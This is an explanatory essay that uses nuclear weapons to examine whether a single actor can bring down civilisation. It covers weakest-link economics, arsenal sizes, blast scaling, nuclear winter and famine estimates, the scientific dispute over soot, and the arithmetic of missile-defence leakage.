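# Nuclear weapons as a model for threats where a single actor can bring down the whole system

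## What does it mean for one actor to be able to bring down the whole system?

Nuclear weapons are explosives that get their energy from the nuclei of atoms instead of the chemical reactions used in conventional bombs. The United States tested and used the first ones in 1945, and nine states now have them. They are also the usual example of a capability so destructive that a single actor could bring down civilisation, however strong or well-behaved everyone else is. The actor might be a state, a leader, a group or one person, as long as they can decide alone to use a weapon.

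Most conflicts are contests, in which the outcome depends on the relative strength of the sides. A town with more police and better locks suffers fewer burglaries, and a large coalition can usually outproduce and outfight a lone aggressor. A well-meaning majority therefore has grounds for hope, because each new ally and each improvement in its equipment shifts the odds in its favor. The claim about nuclear weapons is that they remove these grounds for hope. Testing that claim requires a more exact idea of whether and how the efforts of many parties add up to safety for all.

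### How individual efforts combine

The most useful tools come from the economics of public goods, meaning benefits such as clean air or flood protection that reach people whether or not they paid. Economists had mostly assumed that the amount of such a good is the sum of what everyone puts in. In the early 1980s Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, pointed out that other rules are possible, and three have become standard:

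- **Sum.** Everyone's contributions add together. The Richmond Fed, in an explainer for lay readers, gives the example of cutting greenhouse gases.
- **Weakest link.** The smallest contribution sets the level for all, as in a chain.
- **Best shot.** The largest contribution sets the level for all. Only one country has to deflect an asteroid.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the same rules to the reliability of computer systems and illustrates them with a city under attack. If the city has one wall whose strength depends on the builders' combined labour, the sum rule holds. If the wall varies in height and the enemy will come over at the lowest point, the city's safety depends on the builder who did the least work. If there are several walls, one behind the other, only the highest matters.

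An invented example shows how much the outcome depends on the rule for combining actors' contributions. Suppose that, in a system of 100 actors, 99 careful actors each contribute 1 point to the common safety and one destructive actor contributes minus 10. The system survives if the combined score is above zero.

| Rule | 99 careful actors, 1 destructive | 198 careful actors, 1 destructive |
|---|---|---|
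| Sum | 89: survives | 188: survives |
| Weakest link | −10: falls | −10: falls |
| Best shot | 1: survives | 1: survives |

Under the sum rule, the destructive actor would have to do 99 points of harm just to bring the score down to zero, and each additional careful actor raises that number, so the careful side wins easily. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone loses even if the number of careful actors doubles. The only remedies are to take the capability away from the destructive actor or to change what that actor chooses to do.

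Real cases can fall between the sum rule and the weakest-link rule. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, wrote the pure weakest-link rule as X = min(xᵢ), where X is the amount of safety available to all and xᵢ is the contribution of individual i. His more general formula ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and attaches a weight to each. Giving every contribution a weight of 1 produces the sum rule, while giving the smallest a weight of 1 and the rest zero produces the weakest-link rule. In the example above, if the destructive actor keeps its full weight and each careful actor counts for some fraction w, the score is 99w − 10, and the system survives once w exceeds about 0.10. A working missile defence would be one way to give the careful actors some weight.

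Varian also examined how adding participants affects a system's reliability. If participants differ in how hard they find it to be careful, adding more makes the system more reliable under the sum rule, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds care easy. Under the weakest-link rule, the system becomes less reliable because the group is also more likely to include someone who finds care very hard. If all participants are identical, adding more doesn't change reliability under the weakest-link rule, because the harm comes from the differences between them.

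Two cautions apply when using this theory for weapons. First, economists devised it for people who contribute too little because they are poor or indifferent, and their remedies reflect that. Sandler (2023), in *Global Public Goods*, recommends building up the capacity of the weakest countries, with help from richer states or global institutions. That is sensible advice for a government whose nuclear storage sites have bad locks, but it does much less about a government or group that wants destruction. Second, nobody's contribution falls below zero in the original theory, so the minus 10 in the example goes beyond it.

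The other caution is that actors can sometimes escape the weakest link by protecting themselves separately. Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link rule with Anarchia, an imaginary low-lying island where each resident builds a stretch of the sea wall and the water comes in over the lowest stretch. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objected that a worried resident could build a wall around the whole of their own plot, including the inland side. On a square island split between two residents, the worried one then pays for three sides' worth of wall instead of two, and stays dry whatever the neighbour does. Building separately is wasteful, since the two sets of defences come to five sides' worth of wall and a joint wall needs only four, but the weakest-link rule no longer applies where residents can protect themselves this way.

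For nuclear weapons, it matters whether careful countries can protect themselves when others are not careful. Distance, shelters and interceptors might protect them, but not from some effects, especially nuclear winter, the global cooling that soot from burning cities might cause.

### Two ways for strength to stop mattering

Varian's paper ends with a short model of a pure contest. A defender and an attacker each choose how hard to try, and the chance that the system survives depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. Each side weighs the burden of effort against what it stands to gain, and the side with the lighter burden relative to its stakes has the advantage. If that is the defender, the attacker makes no effort and the defender makes just enough to deter it. If it is the attacker, the defender has to try as hard as it can.

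There are two quite separate reasons why a struggle between good and bad actors might not look like this.

One consequence is that the majority cannot block the attack. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, modelled a defender who has to hold every front against an attacker who needs to break through on only one. Even if the defender has the advantage on each front, its expected payoff falls to zero when there are many fronts, and in equilibrium it sometimes surrenders without a fight. As an illustration, a defence that holds any one front 99 times out of 100 will hold a hundred independent fronts at once only about 37 per cent of the time.

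The other reason is that victory can ruin the winner as well. A state might destroy all its enemy's missiles on the ground in a surprise attack, leaving the enemy unable to strike back. The fires from that attack could still cool the climate enough to wreck the winner's own harvests.

Either of these can hold without the other, though people often conflate them. A terrorist bomb hidden in a shipping container might be impossible to stop and yet leave most of the world intact. The surprise attack just described is the reverse case. Evidence about interceptors and hiding places bears on whether the majority can block an attack, and evidence about fire, soot and food bears on whether anyone can profit from winning. The strong claim, that one hostile actor can ruin everyone against their will, requires both that the attack get through and that the damage reach the whole system.

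### Three readings of the claim

The phrase "one actor can bring down the system" is itself ambiguous. It could mean any of the following:

1. **One weapon does it.** A single explosion is enough, so whoever holds one bomb holds everybody's fate.
2. **One arsenal does it.** A state that fires most of what it has does enough damage by itself, even if nobody fires back.
3. **One attack starts a war that does it.** The opening strike may be small. Most of the destruction comes from retaliation and escalation by others.

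The single-weapon reading depends on the physics of how far the blast, heat and radioactive fallout of one explosion reach. The arsenal reading also depends on how many weapons a state has, what it would aim at, and how the climate and the food supply would respond. The war reading needs evidence about warning systems, launch procedures, promises to allies and how frightened leaders behave, so measuring a bomb's power can't establish or refute it.

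The readings also differ in who counts as a dangerous actor. If one weapon were enough, a group with a stolen bomb would be as dangerous as a superpower. If it takes an arsenal, few actors qualify, and how few depends on how large the arsenal must be. If it takes a war, there may again be many, since anyone who could trigger one counts. A world of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called "easy nukes", bombs that private individuals could make themselves, would have far more actors even if each bomb were no more destructive than today's.

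In the war reading, the system comes down only if other governments respond to the first attack, and each of them has some chance to stop. This is looser than the weakest-link rule, under which nothing the others do makes any difference. Whether the chance to stop matters much in practice is an empirical question.

### Fission, fusion and yield

Two processes release nuclear energy. In fission, heavy nuclei split and throw off neutrons, which split more nuclei in a chain reaction. A fission weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. In fusion, light nuclei (forms of hydrogen) join, which happens only under enormous heat and pressure. A fusion weapon, also called a thermonuclear weapon or hydrogen bomb, gets this heat and pressure from a fission explosion inside it, so it needs fissile material too.

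A weapon's yield is the energy it releases, measured by the weight of TNT, a chemical explosive, that would release the same amount. A kiloton equals a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton equals a million. According to IEEE's *Nuclear Weapons*, the more efficient fission designs yield from a few to hundreds of kilotons, while fusion weapons can yield megatons. The first full test of the standard fusion design, the American "Ivy Mike" explosion of 1952, released 10.4 megatons.

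Most of today's weapons are much smaller than Ivy Mike. The most widely used inventory is *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The highest yield it lists for the current American stockpile is 455 kilotons, less than a twentieth of Ivy Mike's. The most common American warhead, which makes up about 40 per cent of the stockpile, yields 90 kilotons. The lowest yield is 0.3 kilotons, the minimum setting on a bomb with a selectable yield.

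### Warheads and the means of delivering them

The warhead is the part that explodes, and the delivery system carries it to the target. The main delivery systems are land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles, and aircraft with bombs or cruise missiles. One missile can carry several warheads, so counting missiles is different from counting warheads. An American Trident submarine can carry 20 missiles, and Kristensen and Korda estimate an average of four or five warheads on each. A fully loaded submarine would therefore carry 80 to 100 warheads, more than they attribute to all of North Korea.

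Analysts also distinguish strategic nuclear weapons from nonstrategic ones, often called tactical. Strategic weapons are meant to strike an opponent's homeland from far away. The American land-based missile, for example, has a range of about 13,000 kilometres. Definitions vary, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* (2019), most analysts use "nonstrategic" for shorter-range systems with lower-yield warheads, which commanders might use on the battlefield.

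The line between strategic and nonstrategic nuclear weapons is blurry. The United States has put an 8-kiloton warhead on some of its long-range submarine missiles, while its "nonstrategic" bombs for fighter aircraft yield up to 50 kilotons. Short-range weapons can also be powerful. The artillery shell that the US Army fired in a 1953 test, which Gifford (2025) uses as an illustration in *Preparing for Adversary Employment of Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons*, had a yield of 15 kilotons. China regards all its nuclear weapons as strategic, but the US military classes some of them as nonstrategic.

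Russia has the most nonstrategic warheads, roughly 1,800 against 200 for the United States. The American number may rise. In August 2026 two senior officials previewed a Pentagon review that, according to Arms Control Today's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, probably implies buying more types of tactical weapon. One of the officials, Elbridge Colby, spoke of limited options that might avoid "an inexorable spiral". That hope assumes, contrary to the war reading, that a government can use a few nuclear weapons and then stop.

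### Who has how many

Kristensen and Korda give these estimates for January 2026. *Deployed* warheads sit on missiles or at bases with operational forces. *Stored* warheads would need some preparation before use. Deployed and stored warheads together make up the military stockpile. *Retired* warheads are intact but awaiting dismantlement.

| State | First test | Deployed | Stored | Military stockpile | Retired | Total |
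|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1945 | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 1964 | 34 | 586 | 620 | – | 620 |
| France | 1960 | 280 | 10 | 290 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 120 | 105 | 225 | – | 225 |
| India | 1974 | 12 | 178 | 190 | – | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 0 | 170 | 170 | – | 170 |
| Israel | unconfirmed | 0 | 90 | 90 | – | 90 |
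| North Korea | 2006 | 0 | 60 | 60 | – | 60 |
| **All nine** | | **4,012** | **5,733** | **9,745** | **2,442** | **12,187** |

Russia and the United States hold about 83 per cent of the usable warheads. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads, nearly all Russian or American, are on ballistic missiles at high alert. The world total has fallen far below its 1986 peak of about 70,300, with most of the decline in the 1990s. It still falls slightly each year, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. Military stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads during 2025.

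These estimates vary greatly in quality. The American figure is based on numbers that the government published as recently as 2024. There is hardly any official information about the Israeli, Indian and Pakistani arsenals. North Korea may have produced enough fissile material for 90 or more warheads, but it has probably assembled fewer. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, some 200 more than the SIPRI estimate.

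The other standard tally, the Federation of American Scientists' regularly updated *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), has the same world total for 2026. The two tallies have the same lead authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The estimates are also getting harder to make because Britain stopped publishing its warhead numbers in 2021, France announced in early 2026 that it would do the same, and the last treaty under which Russia and the United States declared their deployed strategic forces expired in February 2026.

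## How much could one arsenal destroy?

The United States dropped a bomb with a yield of about 16 kilotons on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. It had killed more than 110,000 people by the end of the year, according to *A Brief Description* (2014), a booklet by the Radiation Effects Research Foundation, the Japanese-American institute that studies the survivors. The city government estimates that about 140,000 died, or roughly 40 per cent of the people who were there. A 21-kiloton bomb dropped on Nagasaki three days later killed more than 70,000 people.

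Hiroshima and Nagasaki are the only cities that have been attacked with nuclear weapons, so every estimate of what hundreds or thousands of them would do is an extrapolation. The physics of blast and heat is well tested. It is much less certain whether smoke from burning cities would ruin harvests around the world, and that matters more for civilisation as a whole.

### What one weapon does

About half of the Hiroshima bomb's energy went into blast, 35 per cent into heat and 15 per cent into radiation. The heat came first, burning exposed skin up to 3.5 kilometres away and fatally burning people in the open within about 1.2 kilometres. The blast, a wave of compressed air, covered the first kilometre in two seconds, wrecked wooden houses out to 2 kilometres and brought down many reinforced-concrete buildings within 500 metres. Both heat and blast started fires, which merged and burned for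 hours.

Radiation reaches people in two ways. The explosion itself gives off neutrons and gamma rays, which travel only a few kilometres through air. According to *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*, people close enough to receive a lethal dose in 1945 were more likely to die at once from blast or heat. Fallout is radioactive material that comes down later, and the amount depends on how high the bomb explodes. Both 1945 bombs exploded too high to dig a crater, but a bomb at ground level throws up large amounts of soil, which returns as radioactive dust. The American Bravo test of 1954, a 15-megaton explosion on a Pacific reef, contaminated about 18,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Wales. Fallout fades quickly at first. Its intensity drops about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so after two days it is roughly a hundredth of what it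 was after one hour.

A bomb with 67 times the yield doesn't destroy 67 times the area. The blast has to compress the air it passes through, and the volume of that air grows with the cube of the distance. The distance R at which the blast still has a given strength therefore grows only with the cube root of the yield Y:

R₂ / R₁ = (Y₂ / Y₁)^(1/3)

*The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives figures for a 1-megaton bomb that explodes 2,400 metres up. Out to 7.0 kilometres, the blast raises the air pressure by at least 5 pounds per square inch (psi), about a third of normal atmospheric pressure, which is enough to destroy a typical house. These distances scale with the cube root of the bomb's yield, so for a 15-kiloton bomb, each is multiplied by the cube root of 0.015, or about 0.25.

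| | 15 kilotons | 1 megaton | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of explosion | 600 m | 2,400 m | 4 |
| Radius of destroyed houses (5 psi) | 1.7 km | 7.0 km | 4 |
| Area of destroyed houses | 9.4 km² | 154 km² | 16 |

The scaled-down height matches the height at which the Hiroshima bomb exploded, and the radius is close to the 2 kilometres of wrecked houses there. A common shortcut for estimating deaths is to count the people inside the 5-psi circle. In a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, that gives about 94,000 deaths for the smaller bomb and 1.5 million for the larger. The scaling rule also means that many small warheads can destroy more than one large warhead with the same total yield. Sixty-seven 15-kiloton bombs can flatten four times as much area as one 1-megaton bomb.

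Heat from a nuclear explosion spreads over the surface of a sphere instead of filling its volume as blast does, so in clear air its reach grows with the square root of the yield. Going from 15 kilotons to 1 megaton extends that reach about eightfold. Haze reduces this increase, but fire still becomes more important relative to blast as yields rise.

The most powerful bomb ever exploded, a 1961 Soviet device of about 50 megatons, would destroy houses over about 2,100 square kilometres by the cube-root rule. That area is large enough to cover almost any city, but it is about one part in 70,000 of the Earth's land. The rest of the country could send help and rebuild, and Hiroshima was back near its prewar population by the late 1950s. A single weapon therefore could not bring down the whole system unless it started a war.

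### From burning cities to failed harvests

The direct effects of many warheads don't add up to the end of civilisation either. In the largest scenario that climate modellers commonly use, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each hit cities in seven countries and kill about 360 million people, roughly one in twenty of the world's population. The argument that an arsenal could ruin everyone rests mainly on what would happen afterwards to people far from any explosion.

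In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated what would happen if a nuclear war set fire to a million square kilometres of forest. According to Superinteressante's *O que é inverno nuclear?*, they estimated that the fires would produce 200 to 400 million tonnes of smoke, enough to block between 50 and 99 per cent of the midday sun across the northern hemisphere. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan added burning cities to the calculation and called the result "nuclear winter". They found that a war of several thousand megatons could lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C, and that even 100 megatons could have severe effects if the bombs fell on cities. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out heat from the oceans. Three-dimensional models later in the decade produced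 milder cooling, though still enough to threaten harvests.

The chain from explosion to famine has six steps, and it can break at any of them.

1. The target area has to contain enough fuel. Researchers measure this as the fuel load, the weight of burnable material (wood, plastics, furniture, vehicles) per unit of ground.
2. The fires have to merge into a firestorm, in which one huge column of rising hot air sucks in wind from all sides. Otherwise the wind pushes the fire along in a line, as in most forest fires, and the heat is less concentrated. Hiroshima had a firestorm and Nagasaki didn't.
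3. The soot has to get above the weather. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain washes it out within days or weeks. In the stratosphere above, there is almost no rain and air mixes slowly between levels, so soot can stay for years. Sunlight helps it upwards, because dark particles warm the air around them and the warm air rises.
4. The soot has to block enough sunlight to cool the surface and weaken the rains.
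5. Crops have to fail over large areas, through cold, darkness, drought or short growing seasons.
6. People have to go without food because stocks, trade and substitutes don't make up for the lost harvests.

Natural events support parts of this chain. Sunlight heated smoke from the Australian fires of 2019 and 2020, which rose as high as 35 kilometres, and instruments could still detect it 15 months later. Only about 0.02 million tonnes of the smoke that reached the stratosphere was soot, hundreds of times less than in the smallest of the usual war scenarios. The fires therefore support the mechanism, but not the amounts of soot those scenarios assume.

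Once the soot is in the upper atmosphere, different models give largely similar results. *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) simulated the effects of 150 million tonnes of soot in a modern climate model and compared them with results from an older one. The average global surface temperature fell by more than 8 °C in both. The last ice age was about 5 °C colder than today. Joshua Coupe told Eos, a magazine for earth scientists, that sunlight at the surface fell by about 75 per cent. Rain and snow decreased by 58 per cent. Soot also destroys ozone, which lets in more ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war confined to India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra skin-cancer deaths in the United States, China and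 Russia, though far more people could die of famine.

### How many would starve

In 2022, Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues published the most detailed famine estimates. They used a climate model to simulate six amounts of soot in the upper atmosphere, and fed the resulting temperature, rain and sunlight into models of fisheries and four crops (maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat). They then estimated how many people each country could feed in the second year, once stored food had run out.

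| War | Warheads on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food by end of year 2 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 | 255 |
| India–Pakistan | 250 | 15 | 16 | 52 | 926 |
| India–Pakistan | 250 | 50 | 27 | 97 | 1,426 |
| India–Pakistan | 250 | 100 | 37 | 127 | 2,081 |
| India–Pakistan | 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 | 2,512 |
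| United States–Russia | 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 360 | 5,341 |

These rows are the basis for the often repeated claims that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. The calculation uses a world population of 6.7 billion. Calories from the modelled crops fall by 7 per cent in the mildest case, by up to half in the 47-million-tonne case and by about 90 per cent in the worst.

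The last column depends heavily on what people do. Xia's team assumed that all international trade in food stops, that farmers don't switch crops, and that half of the grain now fed to livestock goes to people instead. They also assumed that each country gives a survival ration to as many people as it can and nothing to the rest. If no food were wasted, all livestock feed went to people and the world shared food equally, there would be enough for everyone even at 47 million tonnes. The figure of 2.5 billion therefore depends as much on whether countries ban food exports as on the weather. Even these measures would not feed everyone in the 150-million-tonne case, in which the food available worldwide drops by more than 70 per cent. The team also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and damage from ultraviolet light, which makes its estimates too low.

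The famine would fall mainly on countries that didn't start the war. In the 47-million-tonne case, the calories available fall by about 16 per cent in Pakistan and 18 per cent in India, before counting the destruction from the bombs. They fall by 79 per cent in the United States, 82 per cent in China and 89 per cent in Russia, because cold does the most damage at high latitudes. Even a careful country can't keep out the cold as the worried islander could keep out the sea with a wall, but it could store food. Some places would also fare much better than others. Australia would probably still feed itself even in the worst case, because the cooler weather would reduce the wheat harvest it depends on only slightly, or even increase it.

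### The dispute over soot

All these estimates start with soot already high in the atmosphere. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, tried to simulate how it would get there. They modelled the fireballs, the spread of the fires and the rise of the smoke in the scenario of a hundred 15-kiloton bombs on India and Pakistan.

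Their fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the 5 million that the other researchers assume. But the vast majority never rose above about 12 kilometres, and rain soon removed it. The cooling was small, lasted no more than five years and was concentrated in the far north. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. When they instead placed 5 million tonnes of soot between 9 and 13 kilometres up, they got roughly the same cooling as earlier studies. So the two groups largely agree on how much soot would form and what it would do at high altitude, but disagree on how much would get that high.

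Alan Robock of Rutgers, Toon and others objected that the Los Alamos team had modelled the wrong kind of fire. They said the simulation had too little fuel, too much wind and no heat from condensing water vapour, and was too short at 40 minutes. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.*, the Los Alamos researchers added runs with more fuel, defended the wind speed and simulation length, and accepted that the heat from condensation needed more research. Only 6 per cent of the soot reached the stratosphere with a fuel load of about 73 grams per square centimetre, around seven times their figure for Hiroshima.

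They also conceded that their simulation had not produced a firestorm. They argue that firestorms are unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. This is reasonable, since Hiroshima's firestorm burned a largely wooden city, but they haven't shown that a firestorm would leave its soot in the lower atmosphere. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), Wagman and colleagues at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, assumed a given amount of soot and simulated individual fire plumes. Their work suggests that intense fires could well lift soot high enough to affect the climate, but they didn't estimate how likely such fires are.

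Condensation probably does affect how high the smoke rises. Tarshish and Romps (2022), in *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*, argued from theory and simulations that a plume needs the heat released by condensing water to reach the stratosphere. A simulation in dry air will therefore tend to keep the smoke too low. But the same clouds can also rain the soot out. The "black rain" that fell after the Hiroshima bombing got its color from soot from the fires.

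Starr (2026), in *2 Words in an Overlooked Flight Log Reveal a Chilling Detail*, describes how David Romps and colleagues estimated the height of the Hiroshima cloud from the log of the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that dropped the bomb. Its navigator wrote "CLOUD GONE" 97 minutes after the explosion, when the plane was about 750 kilometres away and 7.4 kilometres up. A military memorandum recorded that haze, not the curve of the Earth, had ended the crew's view. If so, the top of the cloud was still above the horizon. If light travelled in straight lines, the cloud would have to have been at least about 16 kilometres high, but air bends light slightly around the Earth, so the true minimum is lower. After 100,000 simulations with varying weather and aircraft positions, the researchers were 95 per cent confident that the plume had reached at least 11.3 kilometres. Tokai (2010), in *Research by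 Hiroshima City University reveals mushroom cloud*, reported an earlier analysis of photographs that suggested the mushroom cloud was about 16 kilometres high.

This strengthens the case for nuclear winter. One small bomb produced a plume 11.3 kilometres high, which reached the layer where soot caused serious cooling even in the Los Alamos climate model. But we can't tell from the height of the plume's top how much of the soot got that high, and a wooden city in 1945 is an imperfect guide to how Karachi or Chicago would burn.

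The sceptical case has another gap. The Los Alamos and Livermore studies modelled 15-kiloton bombs, while the most common American warhead yields 90 kilotons and would set fire to a much larger area at once. The Los Alamos result may therefore not carry over to a war between the United States and Russia.

At the request of Congress, a National Academies committee reviewed the subject in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). It found that knowledge is poorest about how cities burn, what the fires emit, and how people and economies would react. It did no modelling of its own and didn't say which group was right. Some earlier studies assumed that states would fire all their nuclear weapons, but the committee thought about half was more likely. It also wanted scenarios to include a realistic mix of urban and non-urban targets. The committee proposed that several groups run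 their models on the same inputs, as is standard in climate science, and offered four test cases with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads.

These are the inputs that do most to push the estimates up or down:

| Input | Leads to more famine | Leads to less famine |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Dense city centres | Missile silos and remote bases |
| Fuel | Plenty of wood, plastic and oil | Concrete, or rubble that smothers the fire |
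| Type of fire | Firestorm in light winds | Fire that the wind pushes along |
| Height of the soot | Moist air lifts it to the stratosphere | Rain removes it on the way up |
| Human response | Export bans and hoarding | Trade, rationing and eating animal feed |

A United Nations panel is now working through the same questions. The General Assembly created it in December 2024 and asked it to cover topics ranging from climate and radiation to agriculture and the world economy, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The panel has 21 members and is due to report in 2027. The last UN study of this kind dates from 1988. One topic is what the panel calls cascading effects, in which the loss of a few ports, factories or financial centres disrupts supplies everywhere. Speakers at the *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), run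 by Pugwash, the scientists' disarmament organisation, emphasised how fragile global supply chains are. Cascading effects don't depend on soot, so they could cause hunger abroad even if the Los Alamos group is right.

### A device built to kill everyone

Existing arsenals would harm bystanders as a side effect. In February 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, raised the possibility of harming them on purpose. He warned on an American radio programme that hydrogen bombs could be made to spread long-lasting radioactivity, and that enough of them could kill everyone on Earth. He wanted the public to see where work on the hydrogen bomb might lead, and was not proposing such a weapon.

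The idea became known as the cobalt bomb. Neutrons from the explosion would turn ordinary cobalt into cobalt-60, a radioactive form that takes 5.3 years to lose half its strength. Ordinary fallout is most dangerous in the first days, so people can wait out the worst of it in a cellar, but cobalt-60 would last too long for that. The owner wouldn't need missiles because the wind would spread the fallout, and interceptors couldn't stop it.

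As far as anyone knows, no state has built a cobalt bomb, and it's doubtful that one would kill everyone. Spreading one gram of cobalt-60 over every square kilometre of the Earth would take about 510 tonnes. Wind and rain would scatter it unevenly, leaving some regions with much less, and some people would have shelters and stored food.

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, took the idea further in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. His imaginary "Doomsday Machine" sits deep underground, with a computer and sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country, the computer sets off a device that destroys all human life. Kahn used it to test what people wanted from deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening a punishment that outweighs the gain. If the best deterrent is the most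 frightening and certain one, the machine is ideal. Kahn rejected it because nobody could control it, and a single failure would kill everyone. People often compare the Soviet Perimeter system to it, but Perimeter was a means of launching ordinary missiles.

The Doomsday Machine would be the purest case of a single actor able to destroy the whole system. Real arsenals fall short of that, and how far short depends on their size.

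### Which arsenals are large enough

If one state burned several hundred city centres in a one-sided attack, the soot and its effect on the climate would be the same as in a two-sided war that burned the same places. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a paper on emergency foods, warns that even a fairly small one-sided attack on cities might bring a "nuclear autumn" that starves millions. Xia's figures imply that if an American attack produced 47 million tonnes of soot, the United States would lose most of its own food supply even if no bombs landed on it.

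Russia and the United States each have roughly 1,800 deployed warheads. If either fired half of them, it would use about 900, well above the 500 in Xia's largest India–Pakistan case. Either state could therefore plausibly devastate civilisation alone, if it aimed mainly at cities and the soot estimates by Xia and her colleagues are broadly right. A counterforce attack, which targets the opponent's weapons and command system, would burn much less, although many military targets are in or near cities. Even if the soot estimates are far too high, either state could still destroy most large cities on a continent, and nobody knows whether the rest of the world's economy would keep functioning afterwards.

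On the higher soot estimates, China could bring down the whole system by firing most of its roughly 620 warheads at cities. France has 290 warheads and Britain 225, mostly of around 100 kilotons. Each arsenal is close in size to the scenario in which 250 such warheads leave 2 billion people without food, but either country would have to fire nearly all its warheads, and the cities would have to burn as well as the modellers assume. The result would be a global disaster, but probably not the end of civilisation. India and Pakistan have fewer than 200 warheads each, and most are less powerful. Israel and North Korea each have fewer than 100, the number used in the smallest scenario. Any of these four countries could kill tens of millions of people and perhaps cause famine abroad, but probably none could bring down the whole system unless others joined in.

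Bringing down civilisation is also different from killing everybody. Collapse here means that states, trade and industry break down over most of the world. Extinction means that nobody survives, or that too few survive for the species to continue. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), an announcement of a lecture by Toon in October 2026, gives a range of estimates for deaths in a nuclear war from zero to the Earth's population. Toon compares the worst cases to the asteroid impact of 66 million years ago, which wiped out about three quarters of known species.

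Even in the most pessimistic scenario in Xia's table, about 1.4 billion people would still have food at the end of the second year. Many of them might die later from disease, violence or further bad harvests, since the cooling lasts about a decade. But humans would go extinct only if every surviving group died out, including those in Australia and New Zealand and those living on seaweed, fish or greenhouse crops. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, concludes that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. The more realistic worry is that the survivors would be poorer, fewer and less able to cope with later disasters.

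## Why can a stronger side not simply block the attack?

A government facing a nuclear arsenal can try to protect itself by denial, which means making the attack fail. It can shoot down the warheads in flight or strike first to destroy the weapons before launch. Both methods benefit from money, engineering and good intelligence, and a large coalition has more of these than a lone aggressor. If either method worked well enough, the outcome of a nuclear war would depend on which side was stronger.

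### When a good defence is not enough

Bernard Brodie, a strategist at Yale University, explained in *Implications for Military Policy* (1946) why shooting down most of the attackers would no longer be enough. Until 1945, an air force needed months of raids to wear a country down, so a defender who shot down a fair share of the bombers each time could hope to outlast them. Brodie pointed out that ordinary bombs could destroy a city as thoroughly as an atomic bomb, but only through a long campaign by a large air force. With atomic bombs, a few aircraft could do the same damage in one day.

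The defence of London against the V-1, a German flying bomb, shows why a defence that is good enough against conventional weapons can fail against nuclear ones. Over eighty days about 2,300 V-1s hit London, and the city kept working. On 28 August 1944, their best day, the defenders brought down 97 of the 101 V-1s that approached England. If the other four had been atomic bombs of the Hiroshima type, they could have killed more than 350,000 people in a city with 10,000 inhabitants per square kilometre.

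Brodie concluded that even the winner of an atomic war would suffer more destruction than any defeated country in history, and that having more bombs than the enemy would make little difference. He wrote that the American military had until then existed mainly to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". He wanted to do this through deterrence, by guaranteeing retaliation, which doesn't require blocking an attack.

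### The arithmetic of leakage

Suppose an attacker fires N warheads and the defence stops each one with probability p. Then:

- average number that arrive = N(1 − p)
- chance that none arrives = p^N

In an attack with 1,500 warheads, somewhat fewer than Russia or the United States has deployed, a defence that stops 95 per cent of them lets 75 through. A defence that stops 99.9 per cent lets through 1.5 on average, which still leaves a 78 per cent chance that at least one arrives. The table gives the average number of arrivals and, in brackets, the chance of at least one.

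| Chance of stopping each warhead | 10 warheads | 100 warheads | 1,500 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 (89%) | 20 (over 99.9%) | 300 (over 99.9%) |
| 95% | 0.5 (40%) | 5 (99.4%) | 75 (over 99.9%) |
| 99.9% | 0.01 (1%) | 0.1 (10%) | 1.5 (78%) |

To have an even chance of stopping all 1,500, the defence could fail only about once in 2,200 attempts. Nobody could confirm such a low failure rate in advance. Engineers would need about 3,000 realistic tests in a row without a failure just to be 95 per cent confident that the defence fails no more than once in 1,000 attempts.

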